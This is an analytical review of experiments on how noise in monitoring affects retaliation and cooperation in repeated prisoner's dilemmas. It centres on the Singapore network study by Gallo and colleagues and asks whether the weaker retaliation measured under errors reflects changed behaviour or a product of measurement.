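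| | Defected after apparent cooperation | Defected after apparent defection | Retaliation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayaba and colleagues, signals right 90% | 15% | 66% | 0.51 |
| Kayaba and colleagues, signals right 60% | 56% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Evans and Sesmero, no noise | 9% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Evans and Sesmero, noisy payoffs | 36% | 85% | 0.49 |

The lower two rows come from dividing the shares that Evans and Sesmero report. In the noisy game, players defected after 85% of the defections they perceived, almost the same rate as without noise. Evans and Sesmero give this rate as 47%, but their four shares add up to 100%, so 47% is the share of all decisions in which a player perceived a defection and then defected. Dividing it by the 55% of decisions in which players perceived a defection gives 85%. With noise, players became more likely to defect on partners they believed had cooperated,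 and cooperation fell from 68% to 40%.

In the opening round of that experiment's first game, players cooperated about as often with noise (61%) as without it (57%). By the last three games, the rates were 37% with noise and 68% without. The authors suggest that players defected partly to avoid being exploited by a partner whose defection they might miss, and partly because they expected their own defections to go unnoticed.

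There is a good reason for either fear to matter more as signals get worse. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, calculate how likely a player must think it is that the partner uses grim trigger, and doesn't simply always defect, before it is worth starting to cooperate. Under private monitoring, when the gain from defecting is the same whatever the partner does, the minimum probability is

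l × (1 − δ(1 − ε)²) / (δ(1 − 2ε)),

where l is the cost of cooperating divided by what each player gains when both cooperate. With the payoffs from the Tokyo experiment, l is 10/45, and the formula gives 6% when signals are right 90% of the time and 75% when they are right 60% of the time. Most people don't play grim trigger, so these are not predictions of what anyone will do. But a player with the accurate signals can cooperate on the strength of a small hope, whereas one with the poor signals has to be fairly sure of the partner. Opening cooperation in Tokyo was 78% in the first case and 44% in the second.

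When retaliation is this weak, defecting is the better choice. If partners respond only to the last signal, a player who spends 10 points on cooperating gets back about 22 in expected cooperation from the partner when signals are accurate, but less than 2 when they are poor. The players who defected therefore made the right choice given how their partners behaved, although everyone would have earned more if they had all retaliated harder.

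A later experiment suggests that retaliation collapses like this only when signals are very poor. In 2018 Kayaba and colleagues had 112 new students play five games each, with signals that were right either 90% or 70% of the time. Retaliation strength was 0.28 with the 90% signals and 0.25 with the 70% signals, which was not a significant difference. Equilibrium required 0.235 and 0.47, so players with the less accurate signals again retaliated too little.

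The gradual effect of noise is clearest in an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*. After each round, both players saw the same number. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had, and the computer added random noise. The typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) was 0, 1.4, 5.7 or 14.1. Since players received the average payoff for their actions at the end of the game, the noise could affect only what they knew. Here is how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0 is mutual defection and 1 is full cooperation:

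| Typical size of the noise | Gain achieved | Most that theory allows | Weight on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 5.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 14.1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.005 |

The weight on the signal measures how much a one-point change in the last number pushes a player towards cooperating, in a model where the player cooperates when that number exceeds a personal cut-off. The weight fell a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. The cut-off fell as well, so players tolerated lower numbers before defecting. Reacting less to each point is sensible when most of the movement is noise. But in the noisiest game, where theory allows no gain from cooperation, players still achieved almost half of the possible gain, about as much as a comparison group who changed partners every round. Some of the cooperation in noisy games probably doesn't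 depend on the threat of retaliation.

Cooperation declined at every step in this experiment, whereas small errors did little harm in the others. One difference is that players can't identify who defected from a single number alone. Each player can compare it with their own action, but a player who sees 17 after cooperating can't tell whether the other player defected or they just had bad luck, and neither player has a separate record to check.

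### Longer memory or random forgiveness?

A player who ignores some defections might be waiting for a second one before retaliating, or might be forgiving a certain proportion at random. These strategies can look equally mild after a single defection and differ clearly only after two in a row.

Fudenberg and colleagues argue that most leniency comes from longer memory. In their games with errors, a partner's action two rounds earlier clearly affected what players did next, even controlling for the last round. In games without errors, it had no significant effect. They estimated that strategies that look back at most one round accounted for 76% of play without errors but only 33% with them. Their main list of strategies included no random ones, and their simulations showed that with this list they would misclassify a generous tit-for-tat player as one who waits for three defections before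 retaliating. When they added a few random strategies, they still attributed most of the leniency to strategies with longer memories.

Kayaba and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their list of strategies included dozens of generous tit-for-tat variants, which differed in the chance of cooperating after each kind of signal, in steps of 12.5 percentage points. In the 2006 games, tit-for-tat variants that respond only to the last signal made up 71% of play with accurate signals and 56% with poor ones. The most common strategy with accurate signals always cooperated after a good signal and cooperated half the time after a bad one. Signals from two rounds earlier changed the chance of cooperating by at most 13 percentage points, and had almost no effect when signals were poor. Strategies that wait for a second or third bad signal made up 21% of play with accurate signals and 4% with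 poor ones.

Aoyagi and Fréchette also found that players looked only at the latest signal in noisy games and considered older signals only when there was no noise. This is the opposite of the Harvard finding.

The lists of strategies can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler tests on past signals also give conflicting results. The experiments differ in many other ways. Harvard players saw a shared record, so a lenient player could rely on the partner to understand what was happening. Tokyo players had private signals, games that lasted about 30 rounds instead of eight, and little practice, with only three games at each level of accuracy. In the 2018 experiment, where each student played five games at a single level of accuracy, lenient strategies made up 47% of the total with the accurate signals and 25% with the less accurate ones. The most common strategy with accurate signals,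 at 27%, was a hybrid that waits for two bad signals and then forgives half the time. The evidence so far fits a mix of both habits better than either alone, and experience may push people towards longer memory.

Retaliation strength measured from the last round alone can be low because it misses delayed punishment. Suppose the partner always intends to cooperate and the error rate is 15%. A tit-for-two-tats player defects only after seeing two defections in a row, so an extra defection raises the chance of retaliation by 0.15 in each of the next two rounds. The last-round measure gives 0.15, half of the total effect of 0.30. For a player who forgives at random, the last-round measure captures all the retaliation. In the 2006 Tokyo experiment, few players seemed to punish late or for several rounds, so delayed punishment can't explain the retaliation strength of 0.17.

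### Tit-for-tat or Payback?

A second dispute is about the players who do retaliate at once. Tit-for-tat was on every list, but two players who both use it are not in equilibrium in the Harvard games with errors, because after an accident they trade defections and either would do better to stop. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that tit-for-tat was a poor guide to when people cooperate. In earlier experiments without errors, cooperation was common when tit-for-tat was risk dominant, meaning that it earned more on average than always defecting against a partner equally likely to use either. With errors, tit-for-tat passes this test for gifts of 5 and 8 but not for 4, so cooperation should have jumped between 4 and 5. It rose more between 3 and 4, from 32% to 49%, than between 4 and 5, where it reached 61%.

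Bigoni and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed the Harvard data with a different strategy, Payback, among the candidates. A Payback player retaliates once, like a tit-for-tat player. But after defecting first, a Payback player accepts the partner's retaliation and keeps cooperating, as a contrite player does after an accident. This repays the partner, and both return to cooperating. They report that Payback took over most of the support that earlier estimates had given tit-for-tat, and that risk dominance based on Payback does explain when people cooperated.

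We can check the second claim using the Harvard payoffs and an error rate of one in eight. Against a partner equally likely to use Payback or always defect, Payback earns about 5.9 points a game when the gift is 4, compared with 5.1 for always defecting. When the gift is 3, it earns 2.2, compared with 3.4. Payback therefore starts to earn more than always defecting between gifts of 3 and 4, where cooperation rose the most.

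Payback has strong theoretical support, because it is an equilibrium where tit-for-tat isn't, but the case for it depends on a single data set. The two strategies differ mainly in what players do after their partner retaliates against their own defection, which happens in only some rounds of a short game. The choice between them also matters little for this topic, because both retaliate against a first defection, so replacing one with the other barely changes the estimates of leniency. Tit-for-tat's estimated share in the Harvard games with errors was between 4% and 19%, far below the 60% or more who played leniently when the gift was at least 4 points.

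Payback must also be adapted to the game. Dvorak and Fehrler find that, for the payoffs in their experiment, one round of repayment is enough with exact monitoring. With noisy public signals, the player who owes the repayment would rather defect again, because an error may make the defection look like cooperation and end the punishment early. Adding a second round of punishment, in which both players defect, removes this incentive.

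### Talking, and signals that fail together

Under private monitoring, this kind of repayment is possible only if the players can agree that one is due. Communication lets Ann tell Ben when she sees a bad signal, but she needs a reason to be honest. She would invent bad signals if being repaid left her better off than continued cooperation, and hide real ones if it left her worse off. Dvorak and Fehrler therefore look for equilibria in which the punisher earns exactly as much from a punishment phase as from continued cooperation.

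In their experiment, communication raised earnings under perfect, public and private monitoring. But when actions were seen with error, cooperation lasted only if players could talk before every round, not just at the start. Players who could communicate were also more lenient and forgiving, and they told each other about their private signals. So talking helped partly by making retaliation less frequent. Leniency also did less harm than it might have, because a player could ask about a bad signal instead of having to punish it or let it go.

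Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) study another possible remedy, changing how the errors occur. In their main treatment, both players see both signals. If the players choose the same action, the signals are either both right or both wrong. If they choose different actions, the computer draws each signal separately. A comparison group plays the same game, but the computer always draws the signals separately.

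This makes a mismatch between the signals very informative. Suppose each signal is right 90% of the time. With separate draws, two cooperators see one good and one bad signal 18% of the time, so a mismatch is often an accident. With linked signals, two cooperators never see a mismatch, so if Ann cooperated and the signals differ, she knows that Ben defected. Two cooperators will sometimes both appear to have defected, but they can safely ignore that. If only one player defects, the signals still differ 82% of the time. Retaliating only after mismatches would therefore deter most deliberate defection and never punish a pair who had both cooperated.

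To benefit from this pattern, players have to notice it, which means checking whether the signals agree as well as whether the partner's signal is bad. Bao and colleagues point out that people in other experiments have struggled to draw the right conclusions from correlated information. Someone who treats each bad signal as separate evidence would keep punishing a partner even when the two signals together point to an accident.

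## What happens to retaliation when reputations in a network are uncertain?

In the two-player experiments, retaliation hurt only the partner who had defected, and neither player could leave the other. Gallo and colleagues instead put people in networks, where each choice applied to every neighbour and players could cut and form links. When the computer sometimes reversed choices, players cooperated less, and their decisions to defect depended less on how many neighbours they had seen defect. They also seemed more willing to defect when all their neighbours had appeared to cooperate.

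### The design

The participants were 384 undergraduates at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Each of the 16 sessions had 24 students, split into two separate networks of 12. Each student took part in only one of four treatments, and each treatment had eight networks. The choices appeared on screen as "A" and "B", without words like "cooperate" that might hint at the right answer.

The treatments combined two error rates, 0 and 15%, with two speeds of link change. Each network had 12 players, and all 66 possible pairs started out linked. In each later round, the computer drew some pairs at random and let them reconsider whether to be linked. With slow link change it drew 6 pairs, so a given pair could reconsider about once in 11 rounds, and each player could reconsider one relationship per round on average. With fast link change it drew 33, so a given pair could reconsider about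 every other round, and each player could reconsider five or six relationships per round.

When the computer picked two players with no link, the link formed at once if both proposed it. If only one did, the other saw the proposal and could accept or refuse. Then everyone chose an action and saw the points they had earned with each neighbour.

The five-round records covered everyone in the network, including people a player had no link with, and showed actual actions but not intentions. Players couldn't see who was linked with whom beyond their own neighbours.

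An error does more damage in this game than in a pair, because the computer reverses a player's choice towards all their neighbours at once. Among 12 players, it reversed an average of 1.8 choices a round, and only 14% of rounds had no reversals. A player with seven neighbours who all meant to cooperate would see about one of them defect in a typical round, and all seven would appear to cooperate in only 32% of rounds.

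Every network played at least 25 rounds, after which the game had a 50% chance of ending after each round. Cooperation dropped steeply towards the end, as it usually does when players expect the game to end soon, so the researchers based their main results on rounds 2 to 21. They paid each student for six randomly drawn rounds. In each of those rounds, they counted the student's earnings with two randomly drawn members of the network, or zero where there was no link. This kept players from gaining by keeping one good neighbour and cutting links to everyone else.

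### Cooperation and earnings

Gallo and colleagues define a network's cooperation rate as the number of linked pairs in which both players intended to cooperate, divided by 66. Welfare is the total number of points that the 12 players earned in a round. A link between two cooperators adds 6 points to the total, a link between two defectors takes away 6, and a link between a cooperator and a defector adds nothing. From these values, and the average number of links, we can work out roughly how many links of each kind there were:

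| Average per network and round | Slow, no errors | Slow, 15% errors | Fast, no errors | Fast, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0.255 | 0.144 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| Welfare | 56.3 | −20.3 | 96.1 | 21.0 |
| Links | 44.9 | 43.8 | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| Links where both intend to cooperate | 16.8 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
| Links where one does | 20.6 | 19.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 |
| Links where neither does | 7.5 | 14.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 |

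Errors reduced cooperation and welfare in both conditions. The tests treat each network as a single observation because players in the same network influence one another. All four differences are significant at the 5% level (p = 0.003 for cooperation and 0.017 for welfare with slow link change, and 0.024 and 0.028 with fast). The number of links barely changed, but many more of them joined two people who both meant to defect. In the slow condition with errors, players would have earned more with no links, since an empty network earns zero.

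Faster link change seemed to raise cooperation and welfare, but none of those differences was significant at the 5% level. Earlier network experiments without errors had found a strong benefit from letting people change partners often. Gallo and colleagues did not reproduce that benefit, even in their treatments without errors.

The cooperation rate looks low because it counts missing links as failures and requires both players to cooperate. Gallo and colleagues also report how often individuals chose to cooperate, separately for those who opened with cooperation and those who opened with defection. Across both groups, individuals cooperated 60% of the time without errors and 44% with them in the slow condition, and 68% and 56% in the fast condition. These drops of 16 and 12 points are close to the 19-point drop that Fudenberg and colleagues found in pairs with the same benefit-to-cost ratio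 and errors in one of every eight choices.

Changed behaviour explains most of the fall in welfare under errors. Errors multiply every average payoff by 0.7, so if intentions and links had stayed the same, welfare would have fallen from 56.3 to 39.4 with slow link change and from 96.1 to 67.3 with fast link change. It actually fell to −20.3 and 21.0. By this calculation, changed behaviour accounts for 78% of the loss in the slow condition and 62% in the fast one. If we instead value the changed behaviour at full payoffs first and then apply the factor of 0.7, behaviour accounts for 88% of the loss in the fast condition and more than all of it in the slow one, because errors also shrink the losses of a network whose welfare is already negative. The cooperation rate needs no such correction, because it counts what players intended.

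In the first round in Singapore, between 6.6 and 6.9 of the 12 players chose to cooperate in every treatment, even though those in the treatments with errors already knew the error rate. The differences between treatments arose later, as people reacted to one another. In Tokyo, by contrast, students who had very poor signals were much less willing to cooperate from the start.

### How players reacted to their neighbours

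To measure those reactions, Gallo and colleagues estimated how a player's chance of defecting depends on what their neighbours did in the previous round. They kept only choices by players who had just cooperated, so the outcome is a switch to defection. This leaves 1,985 choices in the slow condition and 2,335 in the fast one, a little over half of all choices. They report that the results are the same if they include players who had just defected.

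The explanatory variable that matters most is s, the share of a player's neighbours whose actual action was defection. Another variable, u, is 1 in the treatments with errors and 0 in the others. The model is a logit, which means that the logarithm of the odds of defecting is a sum of weighted terms:

log odds of defecting = a + β₁s + β₂u + β₃su + other terms.

The odds are the chance of defecting divided by the chance of cooperating, so a player who defects one time in five has odds of 0.25. The coefficient β₁ measures how strongly players without errors react to defecting neighbours. For players with errors the reaction is β₁ + β₃, so a negative β₃ means weaker retaliation. β₂ measures how much more likely players with errors are to defect when none of their neighbours appeared to defect. The other terms include the player's number of neighbours and position in the network, the round, and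 personal details such as age, trust in others and attitude to risk. Each player also has their own baseline, because some people defect more than others whatever their neighbours do.

These are the estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Slow link change | Fast link change |
|---|---|---|
| β₁, share of neighbours seen defecting | 4.65 (0.58) | 3.65 (0.47) |
| β₃, change in that reaction with errors | −1.53 (0.76) | −1.69 (0.69) |
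| β₂, change in the starting level with errors | 1.00 (0.65) | 0.81 (0.32) |

Players retaliated in every treatment, but errors reduced the coefficient on neighbours' defection by about a third when links changed slowly and by almost half when they changed fast. In the slow condition without errors, the odds of defecting were about 10 times as high for a player who saw half the neighbours defect as for one who saw none defect (e^(4.65 × 0.5)). With errors, they were about 5 times as high (e^((4.65 − 1.53) × 0.5)). In the fast condition, errors reduced this ratio from about 6 to 2.7.

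When no neighbour had appeared to defect, however, players with errors had higher odds of defecting than players without them, by a factor of 2.7 in the slow condition and 2.3 in the fast one. Only the fast estimate is statistically significant (p = 0.122 for the slow one).

Odds are hard to picture, so suppose that a player with exact records defects 10% of the time when no neighbour has defected. The 10% is an assumption, and the rest follows from the coefficients:

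| Share of neighbours seen defecting | Slow, no errors | Slow, 15% errors | Fast, no errors | Fast, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 23% | 10% | 20% |
| Half | 53% | 59% | 41% | 40% |
| All | 92% | 87% | 81% | 64% |

The higher starting level and weaker reaction of players with errors cancel out when the share of neighbours who appear to defect, s, is 1.00/1.53, or about 0.66, in the slow condition, and 0.81/1.69, or about 0.48, in the fast one. Players with errors are more likely to defect than players without them who see the same thing until s passes that point, and less likely to afterwards. With seven neighbours in the slow condition, uncertainty makes a player less likely to defect once five neighbours appear to defect. With six neighbours in the fast condition, it takes three.

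Most cooperating players were below the crossing point. Based on the numbers of links above, players who meant to cooperate in the conditions with errors saw on average about 51% of their neighbours defect in the slow condition and about 45% in the fast one. The lines are close together at those shares, and uncertainty raises the odds of defecting by about a quarter in the slow condition and hardly at all in the fast one. The lines are furthest apart for players whose neighbours had nearly all cooperated. These players might have kept cooperation going, and without errors they mostly did.

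The pattern combines two changes seen in the two-player games. Above the crossing point, players leave more apparent defections unpunished, as in the public-signal games of Aoyagi and colleagues. Below it, they defect more often on people who seemed to have cooperated, as in the Tokyo games with poor signals. If uncertainty had only made people more tolerant, the line would have become flatter without starting higher.

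### How firm the estimates are

The weaker reaction is narrowly significant at the 5% level in both conditions. The 95% range for β₃ runs from −3.0 to almost zero with slow link change, and from −3.0 to −0.3 with fast. In the slow condition, retaliation with errors could therefore be anywhere from about a third as strong as it is without them to about equally strong. Each estimate comes from 16 networks, eight with errors and eight without. When the researchers left the number of neighbours and the measures of network position out of the model, the slow estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

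An earlier version of the study, based on the same data, reached a different conclusion about slow link change. In *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2020) treated retaliation as unaffected by errors in the slow condition because the change wasn't significant. They explained that players who could seldom cut links had to rely on retaliation even when records were poor. The 2022 article reports weaker retaliation in both conditions, although its coefficients are almost the same (the estimate went from 1.46 to 1.53, ignoring the sign). The main differences are in the other variables in the model and in the standard errors, which allow for dependence among choices by the same player in the earlier version and among all choices in the same network in the published one.

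The 2020 version also contradicts itself by confusing the height of the line with its slope. Its introduction reports that retaliation increased with uncertainty in the fast condition, because players with a given share of defecting neighbours were more likely to switch to defection. Its results section reports that retaliation decreased, because the switch depended less on that share. The results section is right, because retaliation strength is defined as a slope.

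It is unclear from this evidence whether players changed how they reacted, or whether errors in the records would flatten the estimated line even if they hadn't.

### Why errors might have this effect

Gallo and colleagues explain the pattern in two steps. Players react less to a neighbour's defection because they can't tell whether it was deliberate or accidental. This weaker retaliation then tempts more players to defect, even when their neighbours have behaved well.

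Players had less reason to doubt that a defection was deliberate than the error rate suggests. In the slow condition with errors, players chose to cooperate 44% of the time. By the formula used earlier for Ben, the chance that a seen defection was deliberate is 0.56 × 0.85 / (0.56 × 0.85 + 0.44 × 0.15), or 88%. In the fast condition it is 82%. Players could also look at four earlier rounds. Those who treated a typical defection as an accident would usually have been wrong, though a player who saw one defection in an otherwise clean record had good reason to doubt that it was deliberate.

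The argument about weaker threats makes sense, but retaliation was a weak deterrent in these networks even without errors, because it is spread over so many people. Suppose Ann and her neighbours each have seven neighbours. If Ann defects once, she gains 2 points from each neighbour, and each sees one more defector in seven. In the slow condition without errors, this raises a neighbour's estimated chance of defecting by at most 16 percentage points, however likely that neighbour already was to defect. Ann loses 8 points when a neighbour defects, so the chance would have to rise by 25 percentage points to cancel her gain. The neighbour would have to keep defecting for at least two rounds to deter her.

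With errors, the gap is wider. The reaction to one more seen defector is at most 11 points, but 36 are needed, so the neighbour would have to keep defecting for four rounds. In the fast condition, with six neighbours, the same calculation gives two rounds without errors and five with errors.

| | Slow, no errors | Slow, 15% errors | Fast, no errors | Fast, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reaction to one more seen defector | 16 points | 11 points | 15 points | 8 points |
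| Reaction needed to deter, if it lasts one round | 25 points | 36 points | 25 points | 36 points |

Defection can last that long in practice. A neighbour who retaliates against Ann also hurts six other people, who may then defect, and some of that defection reaches Ann. Ann may also lose links, and each lost link to a cooperating neighbour costs her income until a new one forms. But a player who considers only how neighbours react in the next round has a reason to defect in all four treatments, and a stronger one when there are errors. The calculation suggests that people who cooperated in these networks did so partly for other reasons, such as wanting to keep their links or preferring to cooperate.

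In the model, at the same share of defectors, each extra neighbour raises the odds of defecting by about 29% in the slow condition and 14% in the fast one. We would expect this if dilution matters, because a player with more neighbours gains more from defecting and each neighbour has less reason to react. But players with many neighbours may differ in other ways, so the estimate is only suggestive.

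The researchers didn't ask players what they expected others to do, so they couldn't observe whether anyone defected because the threat had weakened. Other motives could also raise the starting level. Players might defect to avoid being exploited, as Evans and Sesmero suggested for pairs, or because errors had reduced what cooperation earns by 30%. They might also expect others to mistake a deliberate defection for an accident. Or they may be retaliating for an earlier defection. If Ben defected three rounds ago and has cooperated since, Ann's defection today looks unprovoked in a model that includes only the last round.

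Whatever the motive, the weaker reaction did little to protect cooperation. Suppose all of a player's neighbours mean to cooperate, but errors make 15% of them appear to defect in an average round. Under the 10% assumption above, a player in the slow condition who reacted as strongly as people do without errors would defect about 18% of the time. With the higher starting level of defection and weaker reaction that Gallo and colleagues estimate for players with errors, the figure is 33%. In the fast condition, the figures are 16% and 25%. The weaker reaction alone would have reduced defection in this example, but the higher starting level raised it by more.

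### Replications and later experiments

Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment or run a later network experiment that adds random errors to people's actions. In September 2025 the economics index EconPapers listed only two works that cite Gallo and colleagues. The finding that uncertainty weakens retaliation in networks therefore rests on 32 networks of students at one university, with one payoff table and one error rate.

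The closest experiments differ in that players could distort their own reputations. Antonioni and colleagues had seven groups of 20 people play on a changing network, where players could pay to falsely improve their records and a link with a defector cost a cooperator nothing. *The Fragility of Reputation under Manipulated Information* describes a more recent experiment in which players could also manipulate how they appeared to others. It reports that cooperation was high and stable in a comparison game with accurate records and free choice of partners. The low cooperation in Singapore, even without errors, may therefore be partly due to the harsh payoffs.

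*The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022) reports an experiment on groups that share a common fund, in which random errors affected the punishments rather than the records. People contributed less and put more effort into punishing.

Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026), in *How to Disrupt a Market*, return to the cybercrime markets that partly motivated the network experiment. In a web-based market, they either disrupted some deliveries or attacked sellers' ratings. Disrupting deliveries made the market less efficient, and sellers sold fewer goods and earned less. Attacking ratings did not reduce efficiency. A disrupted delivery resembles an execution error because the buyer loses both the goods and information about the seller's intentions, whereas an attack on ratings changes only the record. The result fits the idea that errors do more harm when they change what people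 receive, though buyers in a market can switch sellers instead of having to defect on everyone they deal with.

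## Is the weaker reaction a change in behaviour or a product of measurement?

When records contain errors, each apparent defection is weaker evidence that a neighbour meant to defect. A player's own defection would then rise less steeply with neighbours' defection, even if players felt the same about deliberate defection as before. Gallo and colleagues do not calculate how large this effect should be, but the calculations below, based on their reported averages and coefficients, suggest that it could account for most of the drop in Singapore.

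### How much errors should flatten the line

Suppose Ann's log odds of defecting depend on the share of her neighbours who she thinks meant to defect. She can read that share off the screen when records are exact, but has to estimate it when they contain errors. If her neighbours intend to cooperate in a share q of their choices, they are seen to defect in a share o = (1 − q)(1 − ε) + qε. By Bayes' rule, as in Ben's case, the chance that a neighbour meant to defect is (1 − q)(1 − ε) / o after a seen defection and (1 − q)ε / (1 − o) after seen cooperation.

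The difference between the two is how much a seen defection should raise her estimate for that neighbour. It simplifies to

q(1 − q)(1 − 2ε) / (o(1 − o)).

In the slow condition with errors, q is 44% and o is 54%. The chance that a neighbour meant to defect is 0.88 after a seen defection and 0.18 after seen cooperation, a difference of 0.69. In the fast condition, where q is 56%, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.12, again a difference of 0.69. If Ann's attitude to deliberate defection stays the same, errors should therefore cut the coefficient on seen defection to 69% of its former value.

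The four earlier rounds give Ann better evidence about each neighbour, but if her estimates are right on average, a simple regression that pools all her neighbours still gives 0.69.

Ann sees the same noisy record as the researchers, so the flatter line correctly describes how she responds to what she sees, and a neighbour thinking of defecting has to take that weaker response into account. With the usual kind of measurement error, people react to the true facts and only the researcher's record is noisy, so the estimate understates their reaction. Ann's response to a defection that she knew was deliberate may not have changed at all.

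### Three benchmarks

We can compare the data with three predictions. If players treated every record as accurate, they would react as strongly with errors as without. If they allowed for errors but changed nothing else, their reaction would be 0.69 times as strong. If they had been retaliating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile, they would need to react 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as strongly, because errors raise the minimum by that factor.

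| Reaction with errors, relative to without | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inference about intentions alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| What incentives require | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Estimated | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rough 95% range of the estimate | 0.44 to 0.99 | 0.26 to 0.89 |

The ranges assume that the slopes with and without errors are independent, since they come from different networks. They rule out any strengthening of the kind that incentives would require. They also rule out the possibility of no change, but only barely in the slow condition. Neither estimate differs significantly from 0.69. The estimate for the fast condition is lower, which might mean that players there also became more tolerant, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

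Inference should also make the line start higher. Even when all her neighbours seem to have cooperated, Ann should suspect that 18% of them meant to defect in the slow condition and 12% in the fast one. If she reacts to that suspicion as strongly as players without errors react to a seen defection, her log odds of defecting rise by 0.85 and 0.44. The estimated rises are 1.00 and 0.81. For a player who would defect 10% of the time with exact records, suspicion alone would raise that rate to 21% and 15%, compared with estimates of 23% and 20%. Suspicion can therefore explain most of the higher starting level in the slow condition and about half of it in the fast one, without assuming that weaker threats tempted anyone.

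There are two reasons to be cautious about this match. The first is that the 0.69 assumes neighbours' intentions are unrelated. If neighbours tend to behave alike, several defections at once are better evidence of bad intent, and Ann should discount them less. With seven neighbours and a correlation of 0.1 between their intentions, the factor rises to 0.86. Judging by how often linked players both meant to cooperate, the correlation was roughly 0.1 in the slow condition and close to zero in the fast one. Inference alone might then leave the slow reaction at about 0.85 of its former strength. The estimate of 0.67 would be below that prediction, though still not significantly.

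Lower stakes could also produce nearly the same number. Errors cut every average payoff by 30%. If players retaliate partly to earn more later, and their responses to money are somewhat random, their reaction could fall to 0.7 of its former strength even if they never thought about intentions. The two effects together would give 0.49, which is also within both ranges.

The two-player experiments allow a rough check of the formula at other error rates. The New York figures come from the games of Aoyagi and colleagues and are for players who had just cooperated. The Tokyo figures come from Kayaba and colleagues and compare less accurate signals with signals that were right 90% of the time.

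| | Predicted by inference | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| New York, public signals, compared with exact ones | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| New York, private signals, compared with exact ones | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Tokyo 2006, signals right 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Tokyo 2018, signals right 70% of the time | about 0.5 | 0.89 |

The formula fits three cases fairly well and the fourth badly. In the fourth, students hardly reduced their reaction although the signals had become much less informative. People do not discount noisy evidence reliably enough for us to assume that they did so in Singapore.

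### What the coefficient measures

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the interaction coefficient in a logit model measures interaction on the odds-ratio scale. There can be an interaction on the probability scale even when that coefficient is zero, because the same change in log odds moves a probability more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%.

This matters here because errors also raise the starting level. In the slow condition, if a player defects 10% of the time when no neighbour has defected and records are exact, one defector among seven neighbours raises that chance by 7.8 percentage points. With errors, the chance starts at 23% and rises by 8.9 points. In percentage points, then, the reaction to a lone defector is slightly stronger with errors, although the coefficient is a third smaller. Between no neighbours defecting and all of them defecting,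 the rise is 82 points without errors and 64 with them, a ratio of 0.78. In the fast condition, the ratio is 0.62. Retaliation there is weaker with errors whether measured by the coefficient or in percentage points, even for one defector among six neighbours (5.8 points instead of 7.0).

The weaker reaction could be a product of measurement, because a logit measures every effect relative to the unexplained variation in people's choices. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on models of changing networks, warns that an apparent interaction can arise when this variation differs between contexts. If uncertainty made choices 1.5 times as erratic but did not change how players weighed their neighbours' behaviour, the slow coefficient would fall from 4.65 to 3.1, almost exactly the estimated value.

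An experiment in Utrecht gives some reason to take this question seriously. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017), 252 participants played in groups of six that the computer reshuffled after every round. In the sessions with errors, each player had a 20% chance of seeing any other member's choice as its opposite, while points depended on the true choices. In the rounds that allowed players to fine one another, players were more likely to cooperate if they had just seen more others cooperate. The coefficient per cooperator was 0.42 in sessions without errors and 0.21 in sessions with them.

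That is a factor of 0.5, within the range of 0.44 to 0.60 that inference alone predicts for cooperation rates from 20% to 80%. Stakes can't explain this drop, because errors in what players saw didn't change the payoffs. But the effect of a player's own previous choice fell even more, from 2.77 to 0.84. Players know their own choices, so doubt about others' intentions doesn't explain that fall, which looks more like a general increase in erratic behaviour. The halved reaction is also only marginally significant, and since the groups kept changing, players were responding to people in general and not retaliating against the same neighbours.

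### Who is in the sample

In Singapore, players partly chose their neighbours, and someone who keeps a link with a frequent defector is probably more tolerant than average. If players under uncertainty cut fewer of these links, more of the defectors around them will be people they have chosen to tolerate, and the line will look flatter. This could matter most in the fast condition, where players had the most chances to choose their neighbours.

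Neighbours' defections can also be replies to something the player did earlier, so they are not an independent cause. Because the computer reverses choices at random, researchers could avoid both problems when measuring the reaction in the treatments with errors, by comparing players who happened to have many reversed neighbours with players who had few. No similar comparison is possible in the treatments without errors.

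The regression keeps only players who had just chosen to cooperate. It makes sense to study them separately because earlier network experiments, reviewed in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018), found that people in a cooperative "mood" cooperate more when more of their neighbours have done so. But errors change who is in this group. Fewer people cooperate under uncertainty, and a larger share of those who still do may be people who would cooperate whatever their neighbours did.

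Restricting the analysis to players who had just cooperated makes a large difference in pairs. In the New York games, public noise weakened retaliation among these players but raised its strength from 0.11 to 0.34 among those who had just defected. In Singapore, the results are the same with recent defectors included, so the restriction probably does not explain the finding. A smaller complication is that, in the treatments with errors, the computer had changed the last choice of about one in seven of the retained players from cooperation to defection. These players knew their neighbours had seen them defect.

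### Sixteen networks

Each regression includes thousands of choices but only 16 networks, and because choices within a network are not independent, they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Gallo and colleagues allow for this dependence, but their method can understate the uncertainty when there are few networks. Suri and Watts criticised an earlier study on similar grounds, because it added up choices over 80 rounds when most of the difference between its networks was already there at the start.

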